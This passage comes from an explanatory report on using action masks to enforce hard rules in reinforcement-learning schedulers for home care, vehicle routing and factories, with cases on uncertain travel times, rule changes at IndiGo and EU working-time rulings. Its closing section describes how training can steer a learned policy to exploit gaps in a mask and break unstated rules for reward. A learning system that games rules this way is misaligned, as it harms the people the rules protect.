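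Coding errors add up in the same way. If programmers code each of fifty rules correctly with a probability of 0.99, and the errors are independent, all fifty are correct with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require a probability of 0.999 for each rule. Each mask needs its own tests, because a mask that is too strict blocks lawful actions even if the other 49 are correct, and a violation that one mask wrongly allows is blocked only if another mask happens to forbid the same action.

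### Four rules on a delivery route

Strict masks can also make a policy worse at its job. In their 2026 paper on Construct-and-Refine, the method that builds routes and then repairs them, Bi and colleagues tested delivery problems with four rules:

- Capacity: with 100 stops, a vehicle can hold 50 units, and each customer's load is between 1 and 9.
- Backhaul: a fifth of the customers send goods back instead of receiving them, and the vehicle must have room for these too.
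- Duration: a route can be at most 3 units long, on a map 1 unit wide.
- Time windows: the vehicle must reach each customer before a set time.

Strict masks for these rules removed over 60% of the stops from the policy's choices. Bi and colleagues compared this policy with one that trained without those masks and was penalized for violations instead. The table shows how much longer the policies' routes were than those of OR-Tools, Google's optimization software, which had 200 seconds for each 50-stop problem and 400 seconds for each 100-stop problem.

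| Training | Gap, 50 stops | Gap, 100 stops | Problems with no lawful solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict masks | 9.169% | 7.004% | 0% |
| Penalties instead of the four rules' masks | 2.310% | −1.645% | 0% |

With 100 stops, the relaxed policy's routes were shorter than those of OR-Tools. In training, the strictly masked network settled early on a mediocre policy, while the relaxed one learned more slowly and ended up better. Bi and colleagues think the masks left too little to explore. When capacity was the only rule, masking helped slightly, with a gap of 0.857% compared with 0.921% without it. The relaxed policy also had a different reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

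Penalties alone cannot explain the zero in the last column. The paper's appendix names only one mask that stayed on during training, which stops a vehicle from visiting the same customer twice. This implies that the masks for all four rules were off. On problems with 50 stops, removing them left 2.6% without a lawful solution. The program therefore ends with a step that rebuilds the routes with the masks back on. These are the stages for 100 stops when the program also repairs routes by removing and reinserting stops:

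| Stage | Gap | Problems with no lawful solution |
|---|---|---|
| Build without the four rules' masks | −1.715% | 3.10% |
| Repair | −2.886% | 1.90% |
| Rebuild with masks | −2.448% | 0.00% |

The last step adds about 0.4 percentage points to the gap. This figure is rough because the gaps for the earlier stages exclude the problems that had no lawful solution.

The guarantee still comes from masks, but the program applies them only when it issues a schedule, not during training. An employer could do the same, since breaking a rule in a simulator harms nobody. But the final step always succeeds here only because a vehicle can start another route from the depot. With three nurses, that step could leave a visit unfilled.

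Employers also should not expect penalties to work better in general. In the strategy game Huang and Ontañón used, penalties failed on every map but the smallest. One likely reason for the difference is that the game penalty was the same for every invalid choice, while the routing penalty also grew with the size of the violation. The routing policy could therefore learn that arriving five minutes late was better than arriving ten minutes late.

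### Masks built from experience

Designers can also use masks to pass on what experienced managers know. Stappert and colleagues tested this on three problems, with mixed results.

The clearest success was in a car factory's paint shop, where cars arrive in a random order of colors and each change of color costs money. The program can store a car in one of several lanes or release the car at the front of a lane. One mask forbade impossible moves, such as storing a car in a full lane. Two others enforced moves that are provably optimal, such as releasing a car that matches the current color. The last enforced a rule of thumb of storing a car behind another of the same color.

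The program always applied the mask against impossible moves and used the ranked method only for the other three. This is sensible because those three are only advice, and ignoring them does not produce an invalid schedule.

With the largest buffer, eight lanes of eight cars, the policy with all four masks caused about half as many color changes as the policy with none, but with two lanes of two cars, the masks made almost no difference. The masks also sped up learning. In one setting, the unmasked policy needed 500,000 steps to earn a positive reward, while the masked policies earned one from the first episode. Part of that difference arose because the unmasked policy lost 10 points for each impossible move.

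The second problem was to keep a company's electricity use below a limit of 1.24 all day. The program could switch off the air conditioning for 15 minutes, but only three times a day. Its only reward was 1 or −1 at the end of the day. The mask allowed switching off only when the forecast for the next 15 minutes reached a threshold. The table shows the share of days on which the trained policy stayed below the limit.

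| Typical forecast error | No mask, or a threshold of 0.60 or less | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

Without a mask, the policy learned nothing useful in a million steps. A policy that chooses at random uses up its three chances in about an hour and a half, so it almost never completes a day successfully. A hospital that can call in extra staff only a few times a month could face the same difficulty. But a threshold of 1.20 is so close to the limit that the policy has little to learn beyond switching off whenever it can. All the tests also used the same daily pattern of demand. The mask did not guarantee that the policy would stay within the limit, and the best policy still broke it on 66% of days when forecasts were poor.

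In the third problem, a mask made the results worse. A shop orders stock, pays to store it and loses money when it runs out. A well-known heuristic is to order enough to bring the stock, including orders on the way, up to a fixed target. One mask allowed only orders close to the amount given by the heuristic, and another allowed only orders of at least that amount. The table gives average costs.

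| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Better of the two masks | Worse of the two masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The heuristic approaches the best possible policy as lost sales become very expensive. Both masks cut costs by 2% to 5% when a lost sale cost 4, but raised them by 4% to 16% when it cost 1. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because Stappert and colleagues describe training only one policy for each setting.

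### Rules and preferences

A mask for a preference, unlike one for a hard rule, removes lawful actions that the employer could permit, and some of these may be better than the actions that remain. Training cannot correct this, because the policy never tries the removed actions. In the inventory problem, for example, one mask ruled out every order below the heuristic's suggestion, so a policy trained with it could never learn whether ordering less would have been cheaper.

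Suppose the patient at V2 usually sees B, and the agency likes patients to keep the same nurse. If the agency enforces this preference with a mask, only B can take V2. The travel rule forbids B, so nobody goes, although C is qualified and free. If the agency instead takes a few points off the reward for a change of nurse, C makes the visit. A mask for the preference can still work if the program applies it after the hard rules and drops it for any visit that it would leave without a nurse.

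A useful test for whether to mask a rule is whether the agency would rather leave a visit unfilled than break it. If only four of the ten rules in the illustration above meet this test, masking just those four leaves 41% of pairings instead of 11%.

### Choices made at the same time

So far, the program has made one assignment at a time. Some systems let several workers or machines choose at once, each with its own mask, and two actions that are each allowed separately can then break a rule when combined.

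Suppose two nurses, A and B, share one car and must decide at the same moment whether to drive. Either may drive, but not both. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) analyzes a case with this structure, in which three of the four combinations of actions are safe. If each nurse's mask allows driving, both might drive and break the rule. A cautious mask allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other nurse does, so if both nurses have cautious masks, neither can drive.

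Their solution is a set of promises between agents. If B promises not to drive, A's mask can safely let A drive. Before training, the method tests many sets and keeps those whose promises together imply the safety rule and that separate masks can enforce. During training, it tries different sets and favors those that bring the most reward. It changes sets only between episodes, so the agents never act on a mixture of two sets. Adalat and colleagues prove that no combination of allowed actions then breaks the rule, provided the model of the environment is accurate.

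In three of their six test environments, cautious masks could not enforce the chosen rule at all. In another version of this problem, a runner must pass through doors that two helpers hold open by standing on plates. A cautious mask has to allow for the helpers walking away, so it keeps the runner out. Once the helpers promise to stay, the runner can cross. Home care has similar cases, such as a patient whom two nurses must lift together.

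A simpler option for a central scheduler is to let the nurses choose in turn. In the assembly-line system of Ali and colleagues, each workstation first proposes its tasks. If the proposals conflict, the program goes through the workstations in random order. It applies each choice to a copy of the factory's records and recomputes the mask before the next workstation chooses. In the agency, once nurse A has taken the car, nurse B's new mask forbids driving.

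This works for any rule that forbids a combination, as long as each mask takes the earlier choices into account and leaves at least one action. The order matters, though, because whoever chooses first gets the car even if the other nurse needs it more. The check also has to be central, so it would not work if nurses each chose their visits on an offline phone.

Choosing in turn is slow for a large staff. In *Parallel AutoRegressive Models for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Optimization*, Berto, Hua and colleagues (2024) let all vehicles choose at once and then resolve conflicts. If several pick the same customer, the one with the highest priority goes and the others wait until the next step. Of the ways they tested to set priority, using the probability the network gave each vehicle's choice worked better than choosing at random, by distance or by lowest cost so far. With 100 customers and seven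 vehicles, the method built a solution in 0.05 seconds, while five learned methods that build routes sequentially took 0.13 to 0.43 seconds.

But the conflict check detects only identical choices. If A drives to V1 and B drives to V3, they have chosen different visits, so the check passes and the agency needs two cars. A designer would have to add the car rule separately.

*GeoPAR* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids duplicates while assigning tasks. Each vehicle submits a ranked list, and a contested task goes to the vehicle with the highest score. The score includes soft factors such as travel and uneven workloads, while a mask enforces hard limits such as capacity. The guarantee again covers only duplicate tasks and the rules in the mask, and it assumes that each vehicle always has a safe fallback, such as waiting, which may not be safe on a hospital ward.

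The solver that assigns a whole batch at once can enforce the car rule directly, because "at most one of A and B drives" is another constraint. It also doesn't favor whoever chooses first.

### Who ends up with the work

Skill rules can send a large share of the work to a few people. Suppose ten nurses make 100 visits a week, and 30 of those visits need a skill that only two nurses have. Those two must make at least 15 visits each. If the program picks at random among the qualified nurses, they also get their share of the ordinary visits:

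| | Visits per specialist | Visits per other nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Most even split that the skill rule allows | 15 | 8.75 |
| Random choice among qualified nurses | 22 | 7 |

The skill rule accounts for the 15 visits, and the policy accounts for the other seven. If working-time rules limit each nurse to 20 visits, the random policy also uses up the specialists' time on ordinary work, so a few patients who need a specialist get no visit.

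There appears to be no direct evidence on whether masks have this effect in practice. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ekpo, La and colleagues, 2025) names the overuse of highly skilled staff as a risk and reports how simulated emergency teams of three shared their work. The study tested penalties for uneven workloads and poor matches between skills and tasks, but it did not test masks.

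Their results are also too noisy to settle the question. Two versions of the method should behave identically when the penalty's weight is zero, but one split the work 33%, 37% and 30%, and the other 40%, 40% and 21%. With the weight at 1, the version that penalized both problems gave one agent half the work and another only 15%, but its teams completed the task in 7% of attempts.

Fairness is hard to enforce one step at a time. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025) scores a factory schedule as fair if workers like their assigned tasks about equally on average. Even the last assignment can change that score, so the program calculates it only for the finished schedule and adds it to the final reward. A limit on each nurse's visits is easier to enforce because a mask can check the running total. In the example above, however, any limit below 15 would leave some patients without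 a qualified nurse.

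## Late data, uncertain travel times and changed rules

A mask can apply a complete rule correctly and still allow a breach if the facts it checks are out of date or change later, or if the rule itself changes. The table distinguishes four kinds of change, with examples from the three-nurse agency.

| Change | Example | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A record lags behind the facts | B is ill, but the office has not entered it yet | Shorten the delay and store expiry dates |
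| A quantity is only a forecast | C's trip should take 27 minutes but takes 33 | Leave a margin |
| Something happens after the program issues the schedule | A's morning visit overruns by an hour | Check the rest of the schedule again |
| The rule changes | The travel limit drops from 30 minutes to 25 | Update the check, then retrain the policy |

### Records that lag

Suppose B calls in sick at 7:30, but the office doesn't enter the absence until 9:00. At 8:00 the program sends B to V3, and the assignment passes every check. The agency loses an hour it could have spent looking for a temporary nurse.

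The number of visits assigned to absent nurses is roughly the number of absences, times the delay in the data, times the rate at which each nurse gets visits. If two nurses fall ill on a typical morning, the delay is 90 minutes and each nurse gets a visit every 45 minutes, the program makes about four such assignments a day, or two if the delay is halved.

Certificates are easier, because the agency knows in advance when they expire. A program that stores only "medication: yes" needs somebody to change the entry on the right day. A program that stores the expiry date can compare it with the date of the visit. On May 1, it should not assign a May 20 visit to a nurse whose certificate expires on May 15, even though the certificate is still valid on May 1. An expiry date doesn't help if an authority revokes a certificate without warning, because the program can still assign the nurse until someone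 records the change.

The mask can allow for the largest amount that could be missing from a running total. Suppose nurses enter their overruns at the end of the day, and no nurse overruns by more than an hour a day. If the mask treats nurse A's 6 remaining hours as 5, the proof for weekly hours still holds. It fails the first day A overruns by more than an hour.

### A 27-minute forecast and a 30-minute limit

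So far the agency's program has treated travel times as known. Suppose instead that 27 minutes is the forecast for C's trip to V2, and that actual trips with this forecast follow a normal distribution with a mean of 27 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. The mask compares 27 with 30 and allows the trip. The limit is (30 − 27)/5 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a breach is

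P(T > 30) = 1 − Φ(0.6) ≈ 0.27

where T is the actual travel time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More than a quarter of these trips break the limit after passing the check. If the rule limits only the planned travel time, none of them is a breach, so the agency has to know which one the rule means.

A safety margin lowers the risk by comparing the forecast with a stricter limit, but it also allows fewer pairs. For the table, suppose the agency has many nurses and patients, the forecasts for all their pairings are spread evenly between 5 and 45 minutes, and the standard deviation is always 5 minutes.

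| Highest chance of breach allowed for a trip | Longest forecast allowed | Pairs allowed | Average chance of breach among allowed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no margin) | 30 minutes | 63% | 8% |
| 10% | 23.6 minutes | 46% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 21.8 minutes | 42% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 18.4 minutes | 33% | 0.1% |

If the mask accepts at most a 5% chance of breaking the rule, it removes a third of the pairs it would otherwise allow. At 1%, it removes almost half. Better forecasts recover some of these pairs. With a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes, the 5% limit would allow forecasts of up to 25.9 minutes and 52% of pairs.

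In the three-nurse agency, every margin in the table rules out C's trip to V2, and no other nurse may make that visit. The agency has to decide whether leaving V2 without a nurse is better than a 27% chance that C drives for more than half an hour.

### Worst cases and probabilities

A mask can apply a worst-case check to travel times as well as visit lengths. If the agency assumes that no trip takes more than 20% longer than its forecast, a trip forecast at 27 minutes could take 32.4, so the mask forbids it. The longest forecast it allows is 25 minutes. No trip will break the 30-minute limit as long as that assumption holds. It would not hold under the normal distribution above, because a trip with a 25-minute forecast would take more than 30 minutes about 16% of the time.

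A probability-based mask allows an action if the chance of a breach is below a chosen level, as in the table. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Service Routing and Scheduling in Home Health Care*, review earlier routing research that limits the probability of overtime in this way. When times are normally distributed, such a limit becomes an ordinary inequality. For one trip and a 5% level, it is

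forecast + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 30

This mask gives a weaker guarantee, because it accepts some breaches. If an agency makes 20 trips a day, each with an independent 5% chance of breach, at least one breach occurs on 64% of days. To keep the daily chance of any breach to at most 5%, the agency can limit each trip's chance to 0.25%, since the chance of any breach is never more than the sum of the separate chances. This holds even if one traffic jam delays many trips at once. But the stricter limit reduces the longest forecast travel time allowed to 16 minutes and the share of allowed pairs to 27%.

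The level also doesn't reflect how late a trip will be, so a 31-minute trip and a 90-minute trip both count as one breach. Zhang and Zhang describe risk measures that account for the length of a delay as well as its probability. They also describe a method that plans for every distribution close to the recorded one, so that the plan depends less on chance patterns in past data.

Zhang and Zhang's own model uses random samples of travel and visit times to search for the plan with the lowest average cost. It penalizes lateness and overtime, so both are soft rules. A mask could use similar samples for a hard rule by simulating each possible assignment 1,000 times and allowing only those that break the limit in at most 50 runs. The estimated chance of breaking the limit would still be uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points when the true chance is 5%.

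Between the full worst case and a probability is an *uncertainty budget*, which limits how many things can go wrong at once. Take nurse C again, with 8 hours and visits planned for 2 hours that can take up to 3. With a budget of Γ visits, the check is

planned hours + the Γ largest possible overruns ≤ 8

With Γ = 0, C can take four visits, as in the earlier example. With Γ = 1 or 2, C can take three, because they would last at most 7 or 8 hours respectively. With Γ = 3 or more, C can take only two, as in the worst case. The guarantee holds as long as no visit exceeds 3 hours and the total overrun is no more than Γ full overruns.

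### What protection costs in home care

*Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* used budgets of this kind with data from a home-care agency in Texas. Its 144 test problems cover 5,999 visits by 36 caregivers over four weeks in 2018. The study assumes any visit or trip can take up to 20% longer than expected. Its four levels of protection allow for such delays in none, a quarter, half or all of a caregiver's daily visits and trips. At each level, every patient's time window and the ban on overtime must hold even in the worst case the budget permits.

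An exact method then decided which new patients to accept and built the most profitable weekly plan. The table shows average weekly profit in dollars. With wide windows, existing patients could ask for a morning or an afternoon, or state no preference.

| Time windows | No protection | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 5,624 | 5,361 | 5,095 | 4,880 |
| One hour | 5,297 | 5,026 | 4,825 | 4,767 |
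| Exact appointment | 5,297 | 4,796 | 4,735 | 3,306 |

The study's headline figure is an average profit loss of 14.20% for medium protection with one-hour windows. The baseline is wide windows with no protection, so the drop from $5,624 to $4,825 combines the effects of two changes. Narrowing the windows to one hour lowers profit by 5.8%, to $5,297. Adding medium protection then lowers it from $5,297 to $4,825, or 8.9%.

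Most of the loss comes from seeing fewer patients. Across all window types, caregivers averaged 4.34 visits a day without protection and 3.84 at the medium level, and the number of new patients accepted fell from 7.65 to 5.64 out of 25 a week. Some of the loss therefore falls on people the agency turns away. According to the study, protection can reduce access to care if an agency cannot add caregivers.

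Some plans needed only longer gaps between visits, which made them only slightly worse. The gaps have to grow during the day because delays add up. At the medium level, the worst-case start of a caregiver's eighth visit was 34 minutes later than in plans without protection. A mask for time windows therefore needs larger margins at later stops.

The medium level was also the slowest to compute, averaging 34 minutes, compared with 46 seconds without protection and 88 seconds at the high level. If all visits and trips can run late at once, there is only one worst case to check, but if at most half can, there are many combinations. The full worst case is therefore better suited to a mask, which must be computed at every step, although it forbids the most actions.

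The profit figures come from an exact method and depend on the assumed 20%, so a masked policy could lose more or less profit. An agency should replace the 20% with the spread of its own visit and travel times.

### After the program issues the schedule

A mask can't correct a nurse's existing assignments. Lassoued and colleagues list events that disrupt factory schedules, including machine breakdowns, absent operators, canceled jobs and changed deadlines. Their mask for breakdowns stops the program from giving new work to a broken machine. If a nurse falls ill at noon, the agency also has to reassign that nurse's afternoon visits.

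The program therefore needs to recheck the rest of the schedule whenever the records change. Lassoued and colleagues note that rescheduling only after specific events saves computation but can miss gradual changes, and they favor combining it with regular checks. Suppose A falls another five minutes behind at each of six visits. No single delay is large enough to trigger a new check, but A is half an hour behind by the afternoon.

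Sometimes a new check comes too late. If A has one hour left and is in the middle of a visit that turns out to need two, A must either break the hours rule or leave the patient partway through. The program can report the problem, but a person has to choose between them. Only a worst-case check before the visit could have prevented this conflict.

### When the rule changes

Suppose the agency lowers its travel limit from 30 minutes to 25. If the program computes its mask from the written rule, a programmer only has to change one number for the next mask to forbid C's 27-minute trip. Preserving the guarantee doesn't require retraining the policy, because none of the five conditions involves the policy.

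Changing a rule can still require work outside the mask. The program has to check schedules it has already issued against the new limit. It may also need different records. For example, if the minimum weekly rest rises from 36 hours to 48, the program has to look further back in each worker's history.

Some workers may already be unable to meet the new limit. Suppose weekly hours drop from 40 to 35 on a Thursday, and a nurse has worked 37. The proof for weekly hours assumes that remaining hours start at zero or more, but this nurse has −2. The mask forbids any further visits that week but can't undo the extra two hours.

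A learned mask does not change when the written rule does. Its classifier learned from examples labeled under the old limit, so it will probably keep allowing 27-minute trips until somebody relabels the examples and retrains it. A policy that runs without a true mask has the same problem. A designer could make the limit an input and train the classifier on many limits, but the classifier would still only be predicting which trips are allowed.

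A policy can also make worse choices under a new rule, even if the program updates its mask immediately. Bi and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper with routes of 100 stops, training on that paper's loose time windows and testing on the tight ones from 2024. The infeasible rate is the share of problems for which a method found no lawful route.

| Method | Training windows | Infeasible rate on tight windows |
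|---|---|---|
| PIP | Tight | 4.62% |
| PIP | Loose | 31.37% |
| Construct-and-Refine with PIP | Loose | 3.52% |

PIP's network received the tight time windows as input, but it was trained on routes with more time to spare. Its approximate look-ahead mask can't block every dead end, so poor early choices led to missed time windows. When checks at each step can enforce a rule exactly, similar choices would more likely leave visits unfilled than break the rule.

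With 20 repair steps, Construct-and-Refine did better than even PIP trained on the tight windows, and all three runs took 2.3 minutes. The comparison doesn't include a version of Construct-and-Refine trained on tight windows, so it doesn't show how much training on loose windows worsened its results.

PIP's failures did not show up in its average route length. Its routes were on average 0.03% longer than the reference solver's after loose training and 0.26% longer after tight training. These averages leave out the problems that a method failed to solve, so the loosely trained version looked better even though it failed on almost a third of the problems. After a rule change, an employer should count failures and unfilled visits before looking at costs.

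Many rules are announced before they take effect, which gives an agency time to add the new limit to its simulator and retrain the policy. It can also run a solver on the coming schedule to check whether it has enough staff, because retraining cannot make up for a shortage.

### New rest rules at IndiGo

IndiGo, which operates roughly two-thirds of India's domestic flights, had such a shortage in December 2025. The regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), had introduced stricter rules to prevent pilot fatigue. The rules raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48 and cut permitted night landings from six to two, according to the German broadcaster DW. They were announced in January 2024, which gave airlines almost two years' notice. India's aviation minister, Naidu, told parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* that the rules took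 effect in two phases, on July 1 and November 1, 2025, and that IndiGo had promised to comply.

IndiGo canceled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 from December 3 to 5, stranding more than 300,000 passengers, according to figures reported by NDTV. Naidu said the airline's daily flights fell to 706 on December 5.

Associated Press' *Chaos erupts at Indian airports as country's largest airline cancels flights* (2025) reports two explanations for the cancellations. The ministry mainly blamed misjudgment and planning gaps, and said IndiGo had acknowledged that the effect on crew strength exceeded its expectations. IndiGo's chief executive also cited technology glitches, weather and congestion. News On AIR (2026) reports that the regulator's inquiry later found "over-optimisation of operations" and too little operational buffer. These findings concern staffing and planning, not a learned scheduler.

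A correct mask would not have prevented the cancellations, because an airline can obey every limit on pilots' hours by grounding flights. Raising weekly rest from 36 hours to 48 reduces the time in which a pilot can work from 132 hours a week to 120. If this were the only limit, an airline with no spare pilot hours could staff only 91% of the same schedule and would need 10% more pilots to staff all of it. Mathrubhumi reports that IndiGo's crew buffer was zero in December and about 3% by February.

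The regulator responded on December 5 by relaxing the rules, and pilots' unions objected. It withdrew an instruction on weekly rest after requests from several airlines (Nagpal, 2025, *IndiGo flight cancellations*). It also exempted IndiGo from key limits on night work until February 10, 2026, and again allowed up to six night landings (The News Minute, *IndiGo flight cancellations*).

The regulator fined IndiGo a total of 222 million rupees despite the exemption, according to InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). Of that total, 204 million was for continued non-compliance during the 68 days from December 5 to February 10. The regulator also warned the chief operating officer for failing to assess the effects of the winter schedule and the new rules.

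Under these orders, a scheduling program needs a start date, an end date and a list of covered employers for each rule. It should check each duty against the rule in force on the day of the duty, not the day of planning. Under the December orders, a roster drawn up in January for the week of February 9 had to allow IndiGo six night landings through February 10 and two from February 11.

*DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* (Sam, 2026) reports a third extension of relaxations that were due to end on October 31, 2026. They now run until March 31, 2027, and allow up to three landings in certain night hours if the pilot then rests for twice the length of the duty. Airlines say the full rules could require about 25% more pilots, while pilots' associations say repeated extensions undermine safety.

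A November roster prepared before the extension would have used the stricter limits, so it would still be lawful but might use more pilots than necessary. Assuming another extension would be riskier. Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026) reports that the regulator does not plan one, so a program preparing rosters for April 2027 should apply the full rules.

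## Rules that are only partly written down

A programmer can turn a rule into a mask only if the rule is clearly written down, and many workplace rules are not. The condition that the mask expresses the whole rule fails when the programmer leaves a rule out, checks something easier instead, or follows one side of a legal dispute, or when only an experienced planner knows the rule.

The simplest case is a rule that was left out of the mask. Suppose the patient at V1 has complained about nurse A, and the agency has promised not to send A again. If nobody adds the promise to the mask, it still allows A to V1. In the untrained policy, the mask makes this mistake more likely, because blocking the five forbidden actions raises the probability of A to V1 from 0.1 to 0.2. Adding the promise would reveal a shortage, since the only schedule that fills all three visits sends A to V1.

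### Checking something easier

A *proxy* is a measurement that stands in for what a rule is about, as a medication certificate stands in for competence. A mask that checks the certificate would allow a nurse who holds a valid one but hasn't given an injection for years, and would forbid a competent nurse whose certificate has lapsed.

*Automated Personnel Scheduling with Reinforcement Learning and Graph Neural Networks* (Platten, Macfarlane and colleagues) describes a broader proxy at Randstad, a staffing firm that schedules over 40,000 employees into more than 70,000 shifts a week. Randstad groups employees into pools, and anyone in a pool is eligible for all of its shifts. A mask that checks only pool membership would keep allowing assignments for an employee who no longer qualifies until somebody updates the pool.

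Travel time can also be estimated with a proxy. In *Learning State-Dependent Policy Parametrizations for Dynamic Technician Routing with Rework*, Stein, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) simulate a repair company and calculate travel times from straight-line distance at 60 kilometers an hour. This method puts a patient 25 kilometers away at 25 minutes. If the road is 30% longer than the straight line, the trip takes 32.5 minutes at the same speed and breaks the agency's 30-minute limit. An estimate that is right on average is good enough for comparing policies in a simulation, but a hard limit applies to every trip, including one where a river forces a detour.

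An agency can measure this error by counting past trips that were estimated at under 30 minutes but took more than 30. Competence is harder to audit because few agencies record how well each nurse performed each task.

### Travel that counts as work

Whether a schedule exceeds a limit on working hours depends on what counts as work. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Federacion de Servicios Privados del sindicato Comisiones obreras* (2015), usually known as the Tyco judgment, settled one dispute over this question. Tyco installed and maintained security systems across Spain. In 2011 it closed its regional offices, and its technicians began driving company vehicles from home to the first customer and back home from the last. Some customers were more than 100 kilometers away, and one journey took three hours because of traffic.

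Tyco counted working time from when a technician reached the first customer until the technician left the last one. It treated the drive to the first customer and the drive from the last one as rest. When technicians had started and finished at a regional office, Tyco had counted their drives between the office and customers as work.

The EU's Working Time Directive defines working time as any period when a worker is working, at the employer's disposal and carrying out their duties. All other time is rest, and there is no category in between. The Court held that the drives met all three parts of the definition:

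- Technicians cannot serve customers without traveling to them, so the journeys are part of their duties.
- Tyco chose the customers, their order and the appointment times, and could change them. The technicians were therefore at its disposal, although they could choose their route and switch off their phones.
- Travel is an integral part of a job with no fixed workplace, so the technicians were also working while they drove.

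The British government objected that counting this travel as working time would raise costs. The Court replied that Tyco remained free to decide how to pay for the travel, because the directive generally does not cover pay. A scheduler may therefore need two totals of hours for each worker, one for the legal limits and one for payroll.

The difference can be large. Suppose a technician reaches Monday's first customer at 11:00, leaves the last at 20:00, and must be at Tuesday's first customer at 8:00. Each drive between home and a customer takes an hour. The technician works five days that week, each with nine hours between the first arrival and the last departure and no breaks.

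| | Limit | Tyco's count | The Court's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on Monday | At most 9 hours in Spain, unless an agreement sets another pattern | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| Rest before Tuesday | At least 11 hours under EU law and 12 in Spain | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Work in the week | At most 48 hours on average under EU law | 45 hours | 55 hours |

A mask that uses Tyco's count allows this schedule, even though the rest before Tuesday is too short. One 55-hour week is not necessarily a breach, because the 48-hour limit is an average. The proof for weekly hours doesn't help here, because it shows only that the program's total stays within the limit, and the program is keeping the wrong total.

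In *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Sexta)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same reasoning to VAERSA, a public company that maintains nature reserves around Valencia. Its workers meet at a base at 8:00, ride to the site in a company vehicle, finish there at 15:00 and ride back. VAERSA counted the ride out as work but not the ride back. The Court ruled that both rides count as work when workers have to travel together, in the employer's vehicle, at a time and from a place the employer sets. The case did not concern the workers' own trips between home and the base.

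Before that ruling, a programmer could not have looked up the answer. The Valencian court that referred the case had given opposite answers within three months in 2021, relying on the same EU case law.

While a dispute like this is open, the program can calculate the hours under each reading and forbid any assignment that breaks the limit under at least one of them. This may rule out some lawful visits. Which reading is stricter depends on the rule. Counting travel as work makes a maximum number of hours harder to comply with, but a contract's guaranteed minimum easier.

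### When a skill rule may be too strict

People may disagree about whether a skill rule should be hard at all. The company that Stein and colleagues simulate has three expert technicians and three regular ones, each absent on 10% of days. It receives about 180 requests a week for three weeks from a 200-by-200-kilometer area, then clears the backlog. Half the tasks are easy and half are advanced. An expert always completes an advanced task, but a regular technician fails half the time, and the company then has to send someone again.

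Their policy builds each day's routes by scoring every pairing of technician and customer. The score rises with the urgency of the request and falls with the extra travel. If the chance of failure is ρ, the policy multiplies the urgency by 1 − ρ. It also divides the extra travel time by 1 − ρ, because a task that fails half the time takes two visits on average. A 20-minute detour therefore counts as 20 minutes for an expert and 40 for a regular technician on an advanced task. Reinforcement learning sets only the balance between urgency and travel, which can change from day to day.

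Stein and colleagues compared this policy with several simpler ones on 150 simulated months. Three of the simpler policies served the most overdue customers first. The first never sent a regular technician to an advanced task, the second also kept experts away from easy tasks, and the third ignored skill. The learned policy completed about 60% of requests on time, compared with 30% to 45% for these three. It used 7% less working time than the two that restricted assignments by skill and 20% less than the one that ignored skill.

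It did this while making risky matches for only about 7% of customers. About 7% of customers with advanced tasks needed another visit, compared with almost 30% under the policy that ignored skill.

The strictest of the three rules did better than the one that let experts take any task. Without a ban on easy tasks, experts spent time on work that others could do, and advanced requests piled up while regular technicians had nothing to do. Reserving scarce staff for the work that needs them can therefore work better than allowing every lawful match.

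The comparison probably overstates the benefit of relaxing the skill rule, because none of the benchmark policies that banned risky matches could balance urgency against travel. When many customers are overdue, the 2024 version recommends putting more weight on efficient routes, but the abstract Stein and colleagues published in 2025 recommends putting more weight on urgency. Both versions report that a few imperfect matches improve service.

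The main argument against extending the result to clinical tasks that the law reserves for licensed staff is that a nurse who gives the wrong dose may injure the patient before anyone can send a replacement, whereas a failed repair only requires a second trip. To make the same trade-off, the program would need the chance of failure, which the simulation fixes at 50%, and a penalty for an injury. Suppose a visit earns ten points and an unlicensed nurse seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The program would send that nurse rather than nobody whenever the agency set the penalty for harm below 10,000 points. Even if the visit went well, the agency would have broken the law, because the task requires a license.

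Keeping the rule hard can also harm patients by leaving some without a visit. Where the law allows it, clinicians can write exceptions in advance, such as letting a trainee do the task while a licensed nurse supervises. The mask then enforces the exception as part of the rule. Experience beyond the license, such as how many similar wounds a nurse has treated, can go into the reward, where a trade-off like the repair company's makes more sense.

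### Pressure on the gaps

A gap in the mask might seem harmless if few of the allowed actions fall into it. But training may steer the policy toward those actions. The argument has four premises:

1. The mask allows some actions that break the missing rule.
2. The reward does not penalize the breach.
3. In some situations, breaking the rule earns more than any lawful action.
4. Training tries those actions often enough to discover this.

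If all four hold, the same update that improves the policy's other choices also makes it more likely to break the missing rule. Suppose one in five allowed assignments breaks that rule. A policy that chooses at random breaks it in 20% of assignments, but one that has learned that breaking it increases its reward could do so at almost every opportunity.

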